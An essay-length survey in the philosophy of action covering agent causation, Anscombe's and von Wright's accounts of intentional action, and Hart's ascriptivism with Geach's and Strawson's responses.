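Alvarez and Hyman start with the word "movement", since "the movement of her finger" can mean either her moving it or its moving. She causes its moving, and it's easy to confuse this with the claim that she causes her own action. If causing her action is also an action, she must cause that as well, and so on, in a regress like the one about acts of will. If it isn't, we need some principle to tell us which causings are actions, and Alvarez and Hyman can't find one. They find this confusion in Chisholm, who says that whenever a man does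 something A, he makes a brain event happen, which makes A happen. When a man raises his arm, for example, the first "A" is his raising it and the second is its rising.

In their terms, which come from von Wright, the result of a killing is the death, and its consequences are the effects of the death. The killing is the causing of the death. They argue that causing an event can't be the event caused, any more than making a pot can be the pot. So raising an arm isn't the arm's rising. It also isn't an earlier event that makes the arm rise. Such an event would presumably be in the nervous system, where we couldn't normally see it, but we do see people raise their arms. This leaves the view that an action is the exercise of a power to cause an event.

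This gives a different answer to the puzzle about when the queen killed the king. Actions with different results are different actions, so her moving her hand and her killing the king are two actions. Suppose she poisoned him last Tuesday in Elsinore and he died on Thursday in Horsholm. Then she killed him last week in Denmark, and a more exact answer can only list the two events. Davidson would object that she had nothing left to do after moving her hand. Alvarez and Hyman agree that she had nothing left to do, but they don't think it follows that she performed only one action. When a white ball strikes a red one, nothing else needs to happen for the red ball to move, but there are still two events.

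Agent causation doesn't require a gap in the chain of physical causes. When a person raises her arm, both she and an event in her nervous system cause it to rise. The two explanations don't compete, because the neural one explains how she is able to raise her arm, just as chemistry explains how an acid is able to corrode metal. Even if every event that has a cause has another event among its causes, it wouldn't follow that only events are causes.

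The drawback of this view is that agency is everywhere. The acid is an agent too, although it can't choose whether to dissolve the zinc, whereas a person can choose, and for reasons. If so, causation by an agent doesn't distinguish a person's raising her arm from what happens in a test tube. It might still distinguish raising an arm from a spasm, in which a part of the body, rather than the person, makes the arm move. But then we have to know which events a person causes and which only her parts cause. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that we cause the brain events that make our arms rise, and they are unsure whether we cause the contractions of our muscles. They suspect that the boundary is vague.

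Erasmus Mayr's *Understanding Human Agency* (2011) also treats people as one of many kinds of substance that have active powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Alvarez, Hyman and Helen Steward as "causal pluralists", who think that causes include substances, events and facts, and that none of these is more fundamental than the others. On one version of this view, a substance causes something if and only if a change in that substance causes it.

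Steward, unlike the others, relies on the idea that to act is to settle, at the time of acting, something that nothing earlier had settled, such as whether and how one's body will now move (*A Metaphysics for Freedom*, 2012). She thinks that many animals do this. If the past and the laws of nature had already fixed every movement of a bird's head, the bird would have nothing to settle and wouldn't be an agent. Her argument against determinism therefore needs no premise about responsibility, and somebody who thinks that nobody ever deserves blame could still accept it. She keeps Reid's thought that a power to act is also a power to refrain, but extends it to creatures that nobody would hold to account. Her argument requires the laws that govern an animal's parts to leave some of its movements open, which is a large claim about nature. A determinist will say that the bird settles how its head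 moves simply because the decisive causes operate in the bird, whether or not earlier events fixed those causes. The disagreement depends largely on whether that is the ordinary sense of "settle" or a weaker one.

### The answers to Davidson's dilemma

Davidson's dilemma starts from the question of whether a person's causing of her own primitive action is a further event. None of these philosophers thinks it is. Chisholm says explicitly that the man did nothing to cause the brain event. Alvarez and Hyman go further and deny that a causing is an event of any kind, so for them Davidson's question can't arise.

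Agent causalists therefore have to deny that "she caused it" means no more than "she was its agent". Chisholm, O'Connor, and Alvarez and Hyman can all reply that the agent causes something other than the action Davidson asked about. For Chisholm she causes a brain event, for O'Connor an intention, and for Alvarez and Hyman the rising of her arm. Davidson's complaint applies fully only to views like that of Richard Taylor, who said that an agent causes her acts.

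The reply raises a different problem in each case. Chisholm's agent directly causes something she knows nothing about. O'Connor's agent acts, in the first instance, by deciding, which leaves out the many things people do without deciding. Buckareff notes that O'Connor is interested only in free agency, so this may not trouble him, but he hasn't answered Davidson's general question. Alvarez and Hyman have to accept that actions happen at times and places without being events. Mayr and Steward have to defend a general theory of causation before they can say anything special about people.

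Davidson can also restate the complaint by asking whether "she caused her arm to rise" tells us anything more than "she raised her arm", even if the two may differ in form. Chisholm considers a similar question about his brain event, and replies that it arises for every kind of cause. He thinks the only difference between saying that B happened and then A happened, and saying that B caused A, is that in the second case B caused A. If that answer is good enough for events, it should be good enough for agents. He even suggests that causation by agents is the clearer notion, because, as Reid thought, we probably get the idea of a cause from experience of our own power to produce effects.

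The two cases don't seem quite parallel. If we doubt that the motion of Davidson's brick broke the window, we can test this by throwing more bricks. But it is hard to think of an observation that would show that a person, rather than her wanting something, caused her intention. O'Connor can answer that causal production is a primitive relation and that regularities are at most evidence for it. If he is right, our inability to test for agent causation limits what we can know, but the claim still has content. Alvarez and Hyman object, more modestly, that Davidson takes "John killed Jim" to be short for "some act of John's caused Jim's death" without explaining why the second sentence isn't instead short for "John killed Jim by doing something". They find "John caused Jim's death" perfectly comprehensible as it stands.

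### Timing and luck

In 1934 C. D. Broad raised a different difficulty. If a person who raises her arm at noon is the whole cause of the movement, why did it happen at noon, when she had existed all morning? An event can explain when its effect happens because the event itself has a date, but a person doesn't happen at a time. O'Connor discusses this in *Agent-Causal Theories of Freedom* under the heading "Actions Are Datable, Agents Are Not".

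Broad's objection is strongest if the person doesn't change, but real people do change. On O'Connor's account, the probability that a person will form an intention to raise her arm can jump when the chair calls for a vote. This explains why she acted around noon and not at nine. It doesn't explain why she acted at that exact second, but ordinary chancy causes don't explain exact timing either. Nothing about a radium atom, for example, explains why it decayed when it did. Causal pluralists have an easier reply, since they hold that some change in her also caused the movement, and that change happened at a particular time. The objection therefore seems serious only for a view like Chisholm's, on which no other event causes the event that begins the action. Even Chisholm can say that earlier events gave her the opportunity and the motive.

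The objection from luck is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Leo, who is deciding whether to lie and causes a decision to tell the truth. Until that moment there was a chance that he would cause a decision to lie, so there could be a world exactly like his up to that moment in which he decides to lie. Nothing about Leo beforehand, including his character, his reasons and how hard he thought, accounts for the difference, so the difference looks like luck. Peter van Inwagen imagines that God rewinds the universe to just before such a decision and lets it run again, perhaps a thousand times. If the person tells the truth in about half of the replays and lies in the rest, it is hard to believe that the outcome in any one replay was up to her.

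Agent causalists reply that the two worlds differ in what Leo does with his freedom. In each, he determines which decision he makes, and that is what it means for the decision to be up to him. An objector who demands an earlier difference to explain this one is asking for determinism, which agent causalists reject for free decisions. This is a fair reply to that demand, but it works only if we already accept that causing a decision is a way of controlling it. O'Connor's version has an additional problem, because on his view each decision has an objective probability. If that probability is 70 per cent, we should expect about 700 of the thousand replays to go that way, whatever the agent contributes in each. O'Connor could answer that the probability describes how strongly the agent is inclined and doesn't determine what she decides. That may be right, but then her contribution makes no difference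 to the observable pattern.

The luck objection also weakens Chisholm's original argument. Suppose Leo's decision isn't lucky, because he exercises control in making it. Then someone who thinks that only events are causes can say something similar about a decision that Leo's reasons caused without guaranteeing it, namely that his control consists in the fact that his own reasons caused it. The agent causalist must then explain why Leo has to be a cause in addition to his reasons, and the chance that he would decide otherwise isn't enough to explain this.

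### Clarke's combined account

Randolph Clarke tried to combine what was attractive in both views. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the combination, Leo causes his decision to tell the truth, and so does his recognition of the reasons for telling it, together with his intention to make up his mind. Those reasons had some chance of causing that decision, and his reasons for lying had some chance of causing a decision to lie. By a law of nature, neither set of reasons will cause a decision in these circumstances unless Leo causes it too.

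This gives agent causalists something close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, because the reason for which Leo decided is the one that caused his decision. It avoids O'Connor's difficulty about what makes one reading of an intention correct. It also answers Broad's question by giving the decision a cause with a date. The law is suspicious, though, because it guarantees that the reasons never produce a decision without Leo, so we could never find a case in which his contribution was missing and see what difference that made. Philosophers also dispute whether the two kinds of causation can combine in this way, and whether the combination would provide the freedom Clarke wanted.

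Clarke himself came to doubt agent causation. He argued in 2003 that if it exists, causation is "a radically disunified phenomenon". When one event causes another, an object's having a property at a certain time exerts the power that goes with that property, but when an agent causes something, the agent exerts the power. It would be odd for causation to be a single relation if such different things exert the powers. O'Connor answered, as Buckareff reports, that basic powers might come in different types that share only the fact that each adds to what its possessor can bring about.

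Philosophers who think that all causation is by substances don't have Clarke's problem, because on their view persons aren't unusual in being causes. But if an electron is also a substance that causes things without anything determining it to, then being such a cause can't be what makes a person the source of her actions in the sense that mattered to Reid and Chisholm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference may be that a person acts with a purpose. But Davidson's account was also about purposes, and if purpose is needed to explain agency, one might reasonably ask what causation by substances adds to the explanation.

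Some agent causalists appeal to experience. When we make a decision, it seems to us that we are making it, and O'Connor, like C. A. Campbell before him, counts this as evidence for agent causation. Critics find it incredible that we could learn anything about the laws of physics and chemistry from how a decision feels. That reply seems too strong, because someone who feels herself falling can infer that the laws of nature permit falling. A better objection is that it isn't obvious why a decision that Leo caused should feel any different from one that his reasons alone caused.

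## Anscombe and von Wright: understanding action without causal explanation

Davidson and the agent causalists disagree about what causes an action, but both look for a cause. Elizabeth Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright thought that when we ask why somebody did something, we usually want a different kind of explanation. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) is the main source of this view. According to Clark, in *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, philosophers read it for decades largely through Davidson, whose version was easier to follow and left them hoping to fit her insights into a causal theory.

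### The question "Why?"

Anscombe says that intentional actions are the ones to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. She admits that this doesn't get us far, because we can't tell which sense she means unless we already know what a reason for acting is. So she looks at how people answer the question.

A person can reject the question by saying "I wasn't aware I was doing that". A man sawing a plank might say this if you asked why he was making a squeaky noise, but if he said it about the sawing, you would wonder what he meant. A person can also reject the question by saying that a movement was involuntary. Anscombe can't simply rely on the word "involuntary", since it is part of what she wants to explain. But she notices that we know many of our movements without observing them, including the jerk we sometimes give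 as we fall asleep, and that we don't know the jerk's cause in this way. She can therefore identify one class of involuntary movements without circularity. But someone who answers "for no particular reason" doesn't reject the question, just as someone who answers "none" doesn't reject the question of how much money he has in his pocket.

Other answers accept that there is something to explain but give only a cause. Someone who knocked a cup off the table might say she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. She knows this without evidence, so a reason can't differ from a cause only in how the agent knows it. It can't differ only in timing either, because "he killed my father" is a reason for killing a man, even though it is about the past. Anscombe calls the face at the window a "mental cause" and says a motive, like revenge, is not a cause at all. The father's death is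 the avenger's reason only if he thinks of it as a harm and of what he is doing as a harm in return, whereas a face at the window can make someone jump without any such thought. Anscombe concedes that the line between reasons and causes isn't always sharp, as when someone puts a thing down because he was told to.

Davidson could accept nearly all of this. The examples show that a reason has a role that a startle lacks, but a reason could have that role and also be a cause.

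Anscombe also argues that when we call an action intentional, we don't mention any extra feature it has at the time. Suppose such a feature accompanied the contraction of a man's muscles as he picked up a hammer. It would have to make his action intentional under a particular description, such as "picking up a hammer". But nothing about the man at that moment, considered by himself, could determine which description this was. Davidson looked to the action's history for the remainder in Wittgenstein's subtraction, whereas Anscombe looks at the circumstances and at what the agent could say about what he is doing.

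### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late to cure them. The party chiefs who live in the house control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the pumper all this and explained that better men will probably take power if the chiefs die.

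If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he can say that he is filling the cistern, and if we ask why he is doing that, he can say that he is poisoning the household. This gives us four descriptions:

- A: he is moving his arm up and down;
- B: he is operating the pump;
- C: he is replenishing the water supply;
- D: he is poisoning the inhabitants.

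Each answer gives a reason for doing what the previous description mentions, and is also a new description of what he is doing. Anscombe thinks there is one action here, because in these circumstances moving his arm just is operating the pump, and so on down the list. D is the intention with which he does A, B and C. Michael Thompson (1998), in his encyclopedia entry *Intention*, points out that an agent who reasons from end to means goes through the descriptions in the opposite order, from the poisoning to the arm. Anscombe wanted to describe an order in what the man does, and didn't think he had to go through any such reasoning in his head.

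Many other descriptions are true of him. He is contracting muscles with Latin names, casting a shadow that looks like a face on a rockery, and beating out a rhythm with the clicks of the pump. He would normally say he wasn't aware of doing these things, so he isn't doing them intentionally. The order also seems to stop at D. The God and the Good Life teaching guide *Anscombe’s Intention* lists saving hundreds of lives among the things the man is doing intentionally, but Anscombe would probably say that he is poisoning the household in order to save people and isn't yet saving them.

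Anscombe also considers a pumper who knows about the poison but says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job". By her criterion he doesn't poison anyone intentionally, so knowing what you are doing isn't enough for intention. She denies that he could arrange this by an inner act, such as telling himself as he pumps that he only means to earn his wages. But he might want the wages and also want the chiefs dead. Either motive would answer "Why?", and Davidson's poisoner with two motives was meant to show that only a cause could settle which answer is true.

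### Larger actions

Thompson took Anscombe's chain of answers further in *Life and Action* (2008). A woman who is asked why she is breaking eggs may say that she is making an omelette. She explains it by a larger action that is already under way and that it is part of, not by a desire or a belief. Thompson thinks this is the basic way to explain an action, and that "because I want to make an omelette" is a variant we tend to use when less of the omelette-making has happened. He also thinks that the parts have parts. If you intentionally push a stone from one end of a path to the other, you intentionally push it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way. You never do one piece without doing a smaller one, so there is nothing like Davidson's primitive actions.

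Millgram notes that an action can fit into a wider one in two ways. It may get its wider description from what happens later, as the pumping does when the people in the house drink the water, or it may be one of several actions that together make up a whole. Thompson's explanation looks most natural in the second case.

The causalist replies by asking what makes it true that the woman is making an omelette. She has broken one egg and may never finish, and the same egg could have been the start of a cake. The obvious answer is that she intends to make an omelette, and the causalist takes this intention to be a state of hers that started the egg-breaking and keeps it on course. Thompson would say that this gets the order of explanation backwards, because we understand what an intention is only by thinking of an action in progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a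 deep opposition between accounts that explain intentional action by a mental state and accounts that don't.

The problem of two motives also returns. Suppose breaking the last eggs will leave none for the woman's flatmate, and she would quite like that. Is she breaking them as part of making an omelette, as part of annoying her flatmate, or both? Thompson can say that if she isn't acting out of spite, annoying the flatmate is a welcome result and not one of her larger actions. That seems correct, but it assumes we can already tell which of the two she is breaking the eggs for, and this is what Davidson wanted causes to explain.

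### Practical knowledge

The pumper can say that he is pumping without looking at his arm. Anscombe thinks this is typical of intentional action and that the agent's knowledge of what he is doing isn't based on observation. As Frey (2023) explains, the requirement that agents know what they are doing first comes in through the question "Why?", since a person who doesn't know he is doing something can't give his reason for it.

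Anscombe rejects the natural thought that the man knows two different things in two different ways, knowing without looking that he *means* to pump but having to look to find out whether any water is moving. She rejects it partly because it encourages us to push the real action further back, until all the agent does is perform some inner act of will. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, reads her as holding that the agent knows what happens, and not just what he intends.

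To explain how this could be knowledge, Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list. But if the shopper's list says "butter" and he has bought margarine, it would be ridiculous for him to change the list. He should change what is in the basket. Anscombe says, in a phrase she takes from Theophrastus, that the shopper's mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement.

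The agent's judgement can still be false, as it is when he says "I'm buying butter" while putting margarine in the basket. Anscombe's point is about what has gone wrong and what would put it right. Sometimes, though, the mistake is in the list, as when he writes "tackle for catching sharks" on it, goes shopping in Oxford and comes home without any.

Anscombe compares ordinary action with directing a building project from a distance. The director can say what is being built because he gave the orders, but if the workmen ignored him he would say the same thing and be wrong, so it seems odd to call this knowledge. As far as she answers this, she says that such failures have to be rare, at least for the more immediate descriptions of what somebody does, and that without this knowledge what happens wouldn't be the carrying out of an intention. She borrows Aquinas's remark that practical knowledge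 is the cause of what it understands. She seems to mean that the knowledge makes the movements into building or shopping, roughly as a plan makes a pile of bricks into an unfinished house, not that it triggers them.

### The carbon copier

In Davidson's counterexample, a man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor is confident that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson says that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly making them intentionally.

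If we ask this man Anscombe's question, "Why are you making ten copies?", he won't say that he wasn't aware of it, but he won't simply give his reason either. He might say "I hope I am, because there are ten people on the committee". He accepts the question and has a reason, but he doesn't claim to know that he is doing what we asked about. So he seems to show only one of the two signs by which Anscombe recognises intentional action.

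Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, sets out a defence from Thompson and Will Small, who say that it depends on how we fill in the story. Normally the man would check the bottom sheet, and if the writing hadn't come through, he would take out the good copies and write again on the rest. In that case he knows all along that he is making ten copies, even if the first attempt falls short, just as someone can know that she is driving to your house while she takes a wrong turning. If he has only one attempt, Thompson and Small concede that he doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. He gets lucky, like someone who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win and does.

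Kirley objects that they confuse luck with surprise. Suppose you name a number from one to six and roll a die, and you win unless your number comes up. You would expect to win, but you wouldn't win intentionally. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be so nervous on stage that she expects to get it wrong, yet if she gets it right, she does so intentionally. Kirley thinks the difference is that the dancer knows how to do the move, and that you can know how to do something without knowing that you do. A pianist who hasn't practised for years may wonder whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and sit down to find out. The copier with one attempt uses the same skill he would use to make five copies, so his success needn't be a fluke. This seems right to me about at least some versions of the case, and one version is enough for a counterexample.

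Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, defends Anscombe differently. He suggests that making ten copies is like winning a race, in that nobody is doing it unless they will succeed. To know that you were doing it, you would have to know the future. But we could deny that people do such things intentionally, and say instead that the man intentionally presses hard on the paper, which may result in ten copies. The drawback is that hardly anybody would then count as intentionally making ten copies. This defence also conflicts with Thompson and Small's, which depends on the idea that you can be making ten copies even if you never finish.

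A more modest response is that Anscombe never required agents to know everything they intentionally do. Hunter (2015) notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that right after the copier example in "Agency", Davidson adds that an agent must know what he is doing under some description. The copier knows that he is writing. Anscombe says that people often fail to achieve what they finally want, and that only mistakes about the more immediate descriptions have to be rare. Hunter concludes that the two held very similar views. Perhaps they agree about which descriptions the agent must know, but for Davidson the knowledge accompanies an event that reasons have caused, whereas for Anscombe the event wouldn't be an intentional action without it. The copier example does seem to refute the stronger claim that you must know you are doing a thing to do *that* thing intentionally. Carter and Joshua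 Shepherd also reject this claim, using a new kind of case in which the agent's control is central.

### Melden's argument

So far we might think that a person's reasons explain her action without being causes, or that they do both. A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that they can't be causes. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A cause is a distinct thing from its effect, as Hume taught, so we must be able to identify it without mentioning the effect.
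2. When we give a driver's motive for raising his arm, we say that he raised it to signal a turn.
3. This is a fuller description of what he did. It doesn't identify something else that happened as well.
4. So we can't identify his motive apart from his action, and it can't be the cause of his action.

Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, observes that Melden and others took Hume's requirement that cause and effect be distinct to restrict how we can describe them. Davidson's reply shows that this is a mistake, because causation holds between events, while logical connections hold between descriptions. He is also right that wanting to signal and signalling are logically independent, since a person could want to signal and never do it.

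However, Davidson's reply does not refute step 3. With snowblink, we can find the snow and the glow separately, and then discover that light from the snow causes the glow. "He wanted to signal" may describe a separate state of the driver, but "he raised his arm in order to signal" can't be true unless he raised it. Davidson needs the second statement to mean that the first is true and that the desire caused the action. His reply to Melden shows only that it could mean this. His argument that it does has to rest on the example of the poisoner with two motives.

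Von Wright gave a more careful version of Melden's argument in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He considered inferences of this form:

- A intends to bring about p.
- A believes that he can't bring about p unless he does a.
- So A sets himself to do a.

Von Wright argued that to check whether the premises are true, we have to look at what A does and interpret it as action. He also argued that to check whether A is doing *a*, and not just moving in a similar way, we have to attribute aims and beliefs to him. So we can't establish the premises completely independently of the claim that A is doing *a*, or the other way around. A causalist can accept this and reply that it concerns how we find things out. Two things may be distinct even if we never get evidence for one without relying on the other.

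### Setting a system in motion

Von Wright also argued, more ambitiously, that we understand causes only because we understand action. As Raatikainen describes it, he started from Carl Hempel's view that we explain an event, in history as much as in physics, by inferring it from general laws and particular conditions. But we can't tell what causes what from a regularity alone. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm but doesn't cause it. Von Wright thought we can tell which regularities are causal only if somebody interferes with events.

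Von Wright imagined a small part of the world, a system, that can pass through a series of states. It is closed if nothing outside it causes any of the later states. Suppose a kettle of cold water stands on an unlit gas ring. The cook knows from experience that the ring won't light by itself and that she can light it. She lights it, stands back, and ten minutes later the water boils. On other days she leaves the ring unlit and the water stays cold. If she had only watched the ring come on by itself, something else might have both lit it and heated the water. But since she decides when the ring is lit, and nothing else reaches the kettle, she can conclude that the flame boils the water. The lighting of the ring is the result of her action, and the boiling is a consequence.

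According to von Wright, to say that *p* causes *q* is to say that "I could bring about *q*, if I could do (so that) *p*". One might object that "bring about" already means "cause". James Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, reports von Wright's answer that an action and its result are connected logically, not causally. For example, if the ring doesn't light, the cook hasn't lit it. This answer seems inadequate for the same reason as Melden's argument, because a logical connection between descriptions doesn't exclude a causal one. Alvarez and Hyman, who borrow von Wright's notion of a result, think that an agent does cause the result.

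Many causes are also beyond anyone's power. Nobody could have made Vesuvius erupt, but the eruption destroyed Pompeii. Von Wright replied that it did so through smaller events of kinds we can produce, such as stones falling on heads and roofs giving way under a load. Woodward objects that this won't work for galaxies that attract one another. Their relevant resemblance to a stone falling to earth is that the same law of gravity applies, which has nothing to do with what anybody can do.

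Von Wright's formula is about what it is to *think of* a relation as causal, and he concluded that the concept of action is as basic as that of causation. The cook finds out that flames boil water, but they would have boiled it even if there had never been any cooks. His argument could at most show that creatures who never acted wouldn't think about causes as we do, not that actions have no causes. While the cook is experimenting, she has to treat lighting the ring as up to her, but someone else could treat her as part of a larger system and investigate what makes her light it.

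Von Wright (1985) himself accepts that when someone acts, the bodily movements presumably have causes in the nervous system, and he recognises this as the question that worried Kant. By raising her arm, a person can make such events happen in her brain, and some of them happen before the arm goes up. So by von Wright's test she brings about something in the past. In 1971 he had accepted this strange conclusion, but it seems more reasonable to take it as a sign that something is wrong with the test.

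Present-day interventionists, such as Woodward, also connect causation with intervention, but they don't require a person to intervene. They say that one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability. The intervention has to affect the second variable only by way of the first, so lightning could light the ring under the kettle just as well as a cook could. Popa, in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*, finds that von Wright and Woodward both model causal relations on controlled experiments and both use claims about what would happen to deal with causes that nobody can manipulate. But Woodward defines interventions in causal terms and doesn't try to explain causation by means of action, so galaxies are no special problem for him. He also has no reason to exempt actions from causal explanation. If changing what a driver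 wants would change whether he raises his arm, then on this theory his wanting is a cause, and we don't need a strict law to say so. Anscombe could agree that such experiments would have this result and still say that they don't show what the driver takes himself to be doing.

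## Hart and Strawson: ascribing acts and holding people responsible

Anscombe and von Wright doubted that we explain actions by finding their causes, but they assumed that "she raised her arm" describes something that happened. In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), H. L. A. Hart, a former barrister, questioned this assumption. He thought that philosophers had treated such sentences as descriptions and then looked for the psychological ingredient they supposedly described.

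### "He did it" as a verdict

Hart's model was the law of contract. A student learns that a valid contract needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance, sometimes a written memorandum, and "consideration", roughly something given in return. But a claim can still fail when all these conditions hold, for example because one party lied to or threatened the other. So the student also has to learn what can follow the word "unless". Hart called concepts like this "defeasible", a word he borrowed from property law.

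Hart thought that action is a defeasible concept too. Suppose we see Smith's hammer strike a woman, and we say "Smith hit her". Then we learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that she was about to hit him, or that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. Hart says we would no longer be willing to say "he did it", at least without qualification. Yet we weren't wrong about anything we saw. As Duarte d'Almeida reconstructs the argument, our statement can't have been a mere description of what we saw, or we would have no reason to take it back. Hart concluded that it was more like a judge's decision, which is supported by the facts but doesn't just describe them, and that we use such sentences mainly to admit liability, accuse people and ascribe responsibility.

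Hart allowed exceptions. A landowner who says "this is mine" while showing visitors round his fields is only informing them, whereas a father who says "this is yours" as he hands his son his gold watch is giving him the watch, not describing who owns it. Hart said that verbs of action also have a descriptive use, especially in the present and future tenses.

This gives an unusual answer to Wittgenstein's subtraction question. For Hart, what is left over is that we hold somebody to account for the movement, under rules we accept, and nothing has defeated the charge. It is not a cause or an intention. Calling the movement "voluntary" only rules out a mixed collection of excuses. Hart thought this makes action a social concept, like property, but the comparison is a bit awkward for him. A castaway alone on an island may not legally own it, but he does build a hut there, whether or not anybody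 could call him to account for doing so.

### Geach's objection

Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, named Hart's view and tried to refute it. He complained that Hart had chosen his examples badly, because most of what people do on purpose, like making tea, calls for neither blame nor excuse, and it would be melodramatic to talk of "imputing" it to them.

He also thought that people can hold someone responsible without believing that the person acted voluntarily. In his example, a man falls off a coconut palm and breaks a bystander's neck. The community punishes even accidental killing with death, and the dead man's brother demands blood. The chief tells the culprit to stand under the tree and the brother to climb it, fall off and break the culprit's neck. The brother declines. He may still think that the culprit deserves to die, but he evidently knows the difference between doing such a thing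 on purpose and having it happen to you.

Geach's best-known objection is about logic. Imagine a detective who reasons as follows:

1. If Smith hit her, there is blood on his hammer.
2. Smith hit her.
3. So there is blood on his hammer.

A detective who has reached only step 1 hasn't accused Smith of anything. She might check the hammer, find it clean and send him home. Her sentence contains the words "Smith hit her", but they ascribe nothing to him. Steps 1 and 2 together plainly imply step 3, which they can do only if "Smith hit her" means the same thing both times. If its meaning in step 2 consisted in ascribing responsibility to Smith, it would have to mean something else in step 1, where nobody ascribes anything, and the argument would fail because it used the same words in two senses.

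Geach's own examples were "true" and "bad". If I say "If gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad", I condemn neither. He inferred that we have to explain condemning a thing in terms of the more general notion of predicating "bad" of it, not the other way round, and he thought the same of "intentional" and "done on purpose". The underlying point is that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it, and Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this point after the logician Gottlob Frege.

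Hart accepted the criticism. When he collected his essays on punishment and responsibility in 1968, he left out the 1949 paper, citing objections by Geach and George Pitcher. Twenty years later he told an interviewer that the paper contained some useful and true things, but that he had been wrong to say that a statement about what someone did is an ascription and not a description.

### What survives of Hart's thesis

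Duarte d'Almeida thinks that Hart gave up too much. Hart had claimed that people who say "he did it" are typically ascribing responsibility, and that nobody can give the meaning of "he did it" by listing necessary and sufficient conditions. Geach showed that the claim about meaning doesn't follow from the claim about what speakers are doing, but Hart didn't need that inference. His reason for the claim about meaning was that action is a defeasible concept. He gave the same reason in the case of contracts, where he never suggested that judges use words in some special, non-descriptive way. Loui (1995) says in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that even Hart's critics have found defeasibility the most agreeable part of his paper.

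Duarte d'Almeida seems right about how Hart's argument works, but Hart's own four defences suggest that action isn't defeasible in the way he thought. If the woman was about to attack Smith, he still hit her, and on purpose. If a bully threatened Smith, he still hit her, because of the threat. A madman can hit someone deliberately. And if she walked into the path of the hammer, Smith hit her by accident. This was still something he did by Davidson's criterion, because he was intentionally swinging the hammer, and his swing was also his hitting her. We would deny that he had done anything only if, say, somebody had seized his arm and swung it for him. So the defences mostly defeat the charge against Smith and leave it true that he acted, which is why Hart's theory works better for blame than for action.

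Others have tried to answer Geach directly. Ring, in *Meaning and Deeds*, starts with John Searle, who had made much the same objection as Geach. Searle had to explain how "promise" can have the same meaning in "I promise", which we say to make a promise, and in "if I promise", which we don't. He said that in saying "if I promise" we suppose the act that we perform in saying "I promise". Ring points out that Searle's opponents can give the same answer. Ring discusses the word "good", but we could extend the idea to action and say that in saying "if Smith hit her" we suppose the charge that we make in saying "Smith hit her".

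Ring gives up the old assumption that a sentence used to perform such an act can't be true or false. This makes the position easier to defend but less distinctive. If it can be true that Smith hit her, it is hard to see how we could explain what makes it true without mentioning what happened between Smith and the hammer.

Geach's own answer was that to ascribe an act to somebody is to say what caused it. He pointed out that the Greek words for "cause" and "responsible" are related. But he didn't think the cause was an earlier event. Hume had defined the will as an impression we feel when we "knowingly give rise to" a movement of the body or a new perception of the mind, and had then discussed how the impression relates to the movement. Geach thought the impression was a myth, and that Hume's definition sounds plausible only because of the words "knowingly give rise to". Without the impression,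 there is only one event and a person who gives rise to it. This is very close to agent causation, and Geach admitted he had no adequate theory of causality to support it.

### Strawson on persons

P. F. Strawson also wrote about ascribing things to people, in the third chapter of *Individuals* (1959), but he used the word in a weaker sense. To ascribe an act or a state to someone, in this sense, is just to say, truly or falsely, that she did it or is in it, so Geach's objection doesn't apply. Strawson wanted to know what sort of thing we ascribe acts and states to. He called his method "descriptive metaphysics". Its aim, in his words as quoted by Heawood (2006) in *Peter Strawson (1919-2006)*, was to describe "the actual structure of our thought about the world".

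We say that the same person is six feet tall and has a headache. Strawson asked why we ascribe headaches to anything at all, and why we ascribe them to the very thing that has a height. Descartes would have said that, strictly, the headache belongs to a mind and the height to a body. Some philosophers have gone further and said that experiences don't belong to anything, and that "having" them is only a matter of their depending causally on a particular body.

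Strawson argued that the defenders of this "no-ownership" view can't state it. They want to say that all my experiences depend on this body. If they leave out the word "my", the claim is false, because other people's experiences don't depend on this body. If they keep the word, they rely on the kind of ownership they deny.

His argument against Descartes is more complicated. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the chapter set it out roughly like this:

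1. If you can ascribe states of consciousness to yourself, you can ascribe them to others.
2. If you can ascribe them to others, you must be able to identify others.
3. You can't identify others if they are purely mental subjects.
4. So if you can ascribe states of consciousness to yourself, others are not purely mental subjects.

Strawson argues that I can say that I am in pain only if I know what it would be for someone else to be in pain, because predicates are general. To understand "is in pain", I must understand that it could be true of any of a range of individuals, and be able to tell them apart. If I had no idea what it would be for somebody else to be in pain, the word "I" in "I am in pain" wouldn't distinguish me from anyone, and I might as well just say "pain". This doesn't require that anyone else exists, only that I would know how to apply the predicate to them if they did.

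As for step 3, identifying another mind as the one that belongs to that body over there, as mine belongs to this one, assumes that I already think of mine as one mind among others, which is what we were trying to explain. We also couldn't tell whether that body had one mind or a hundred.

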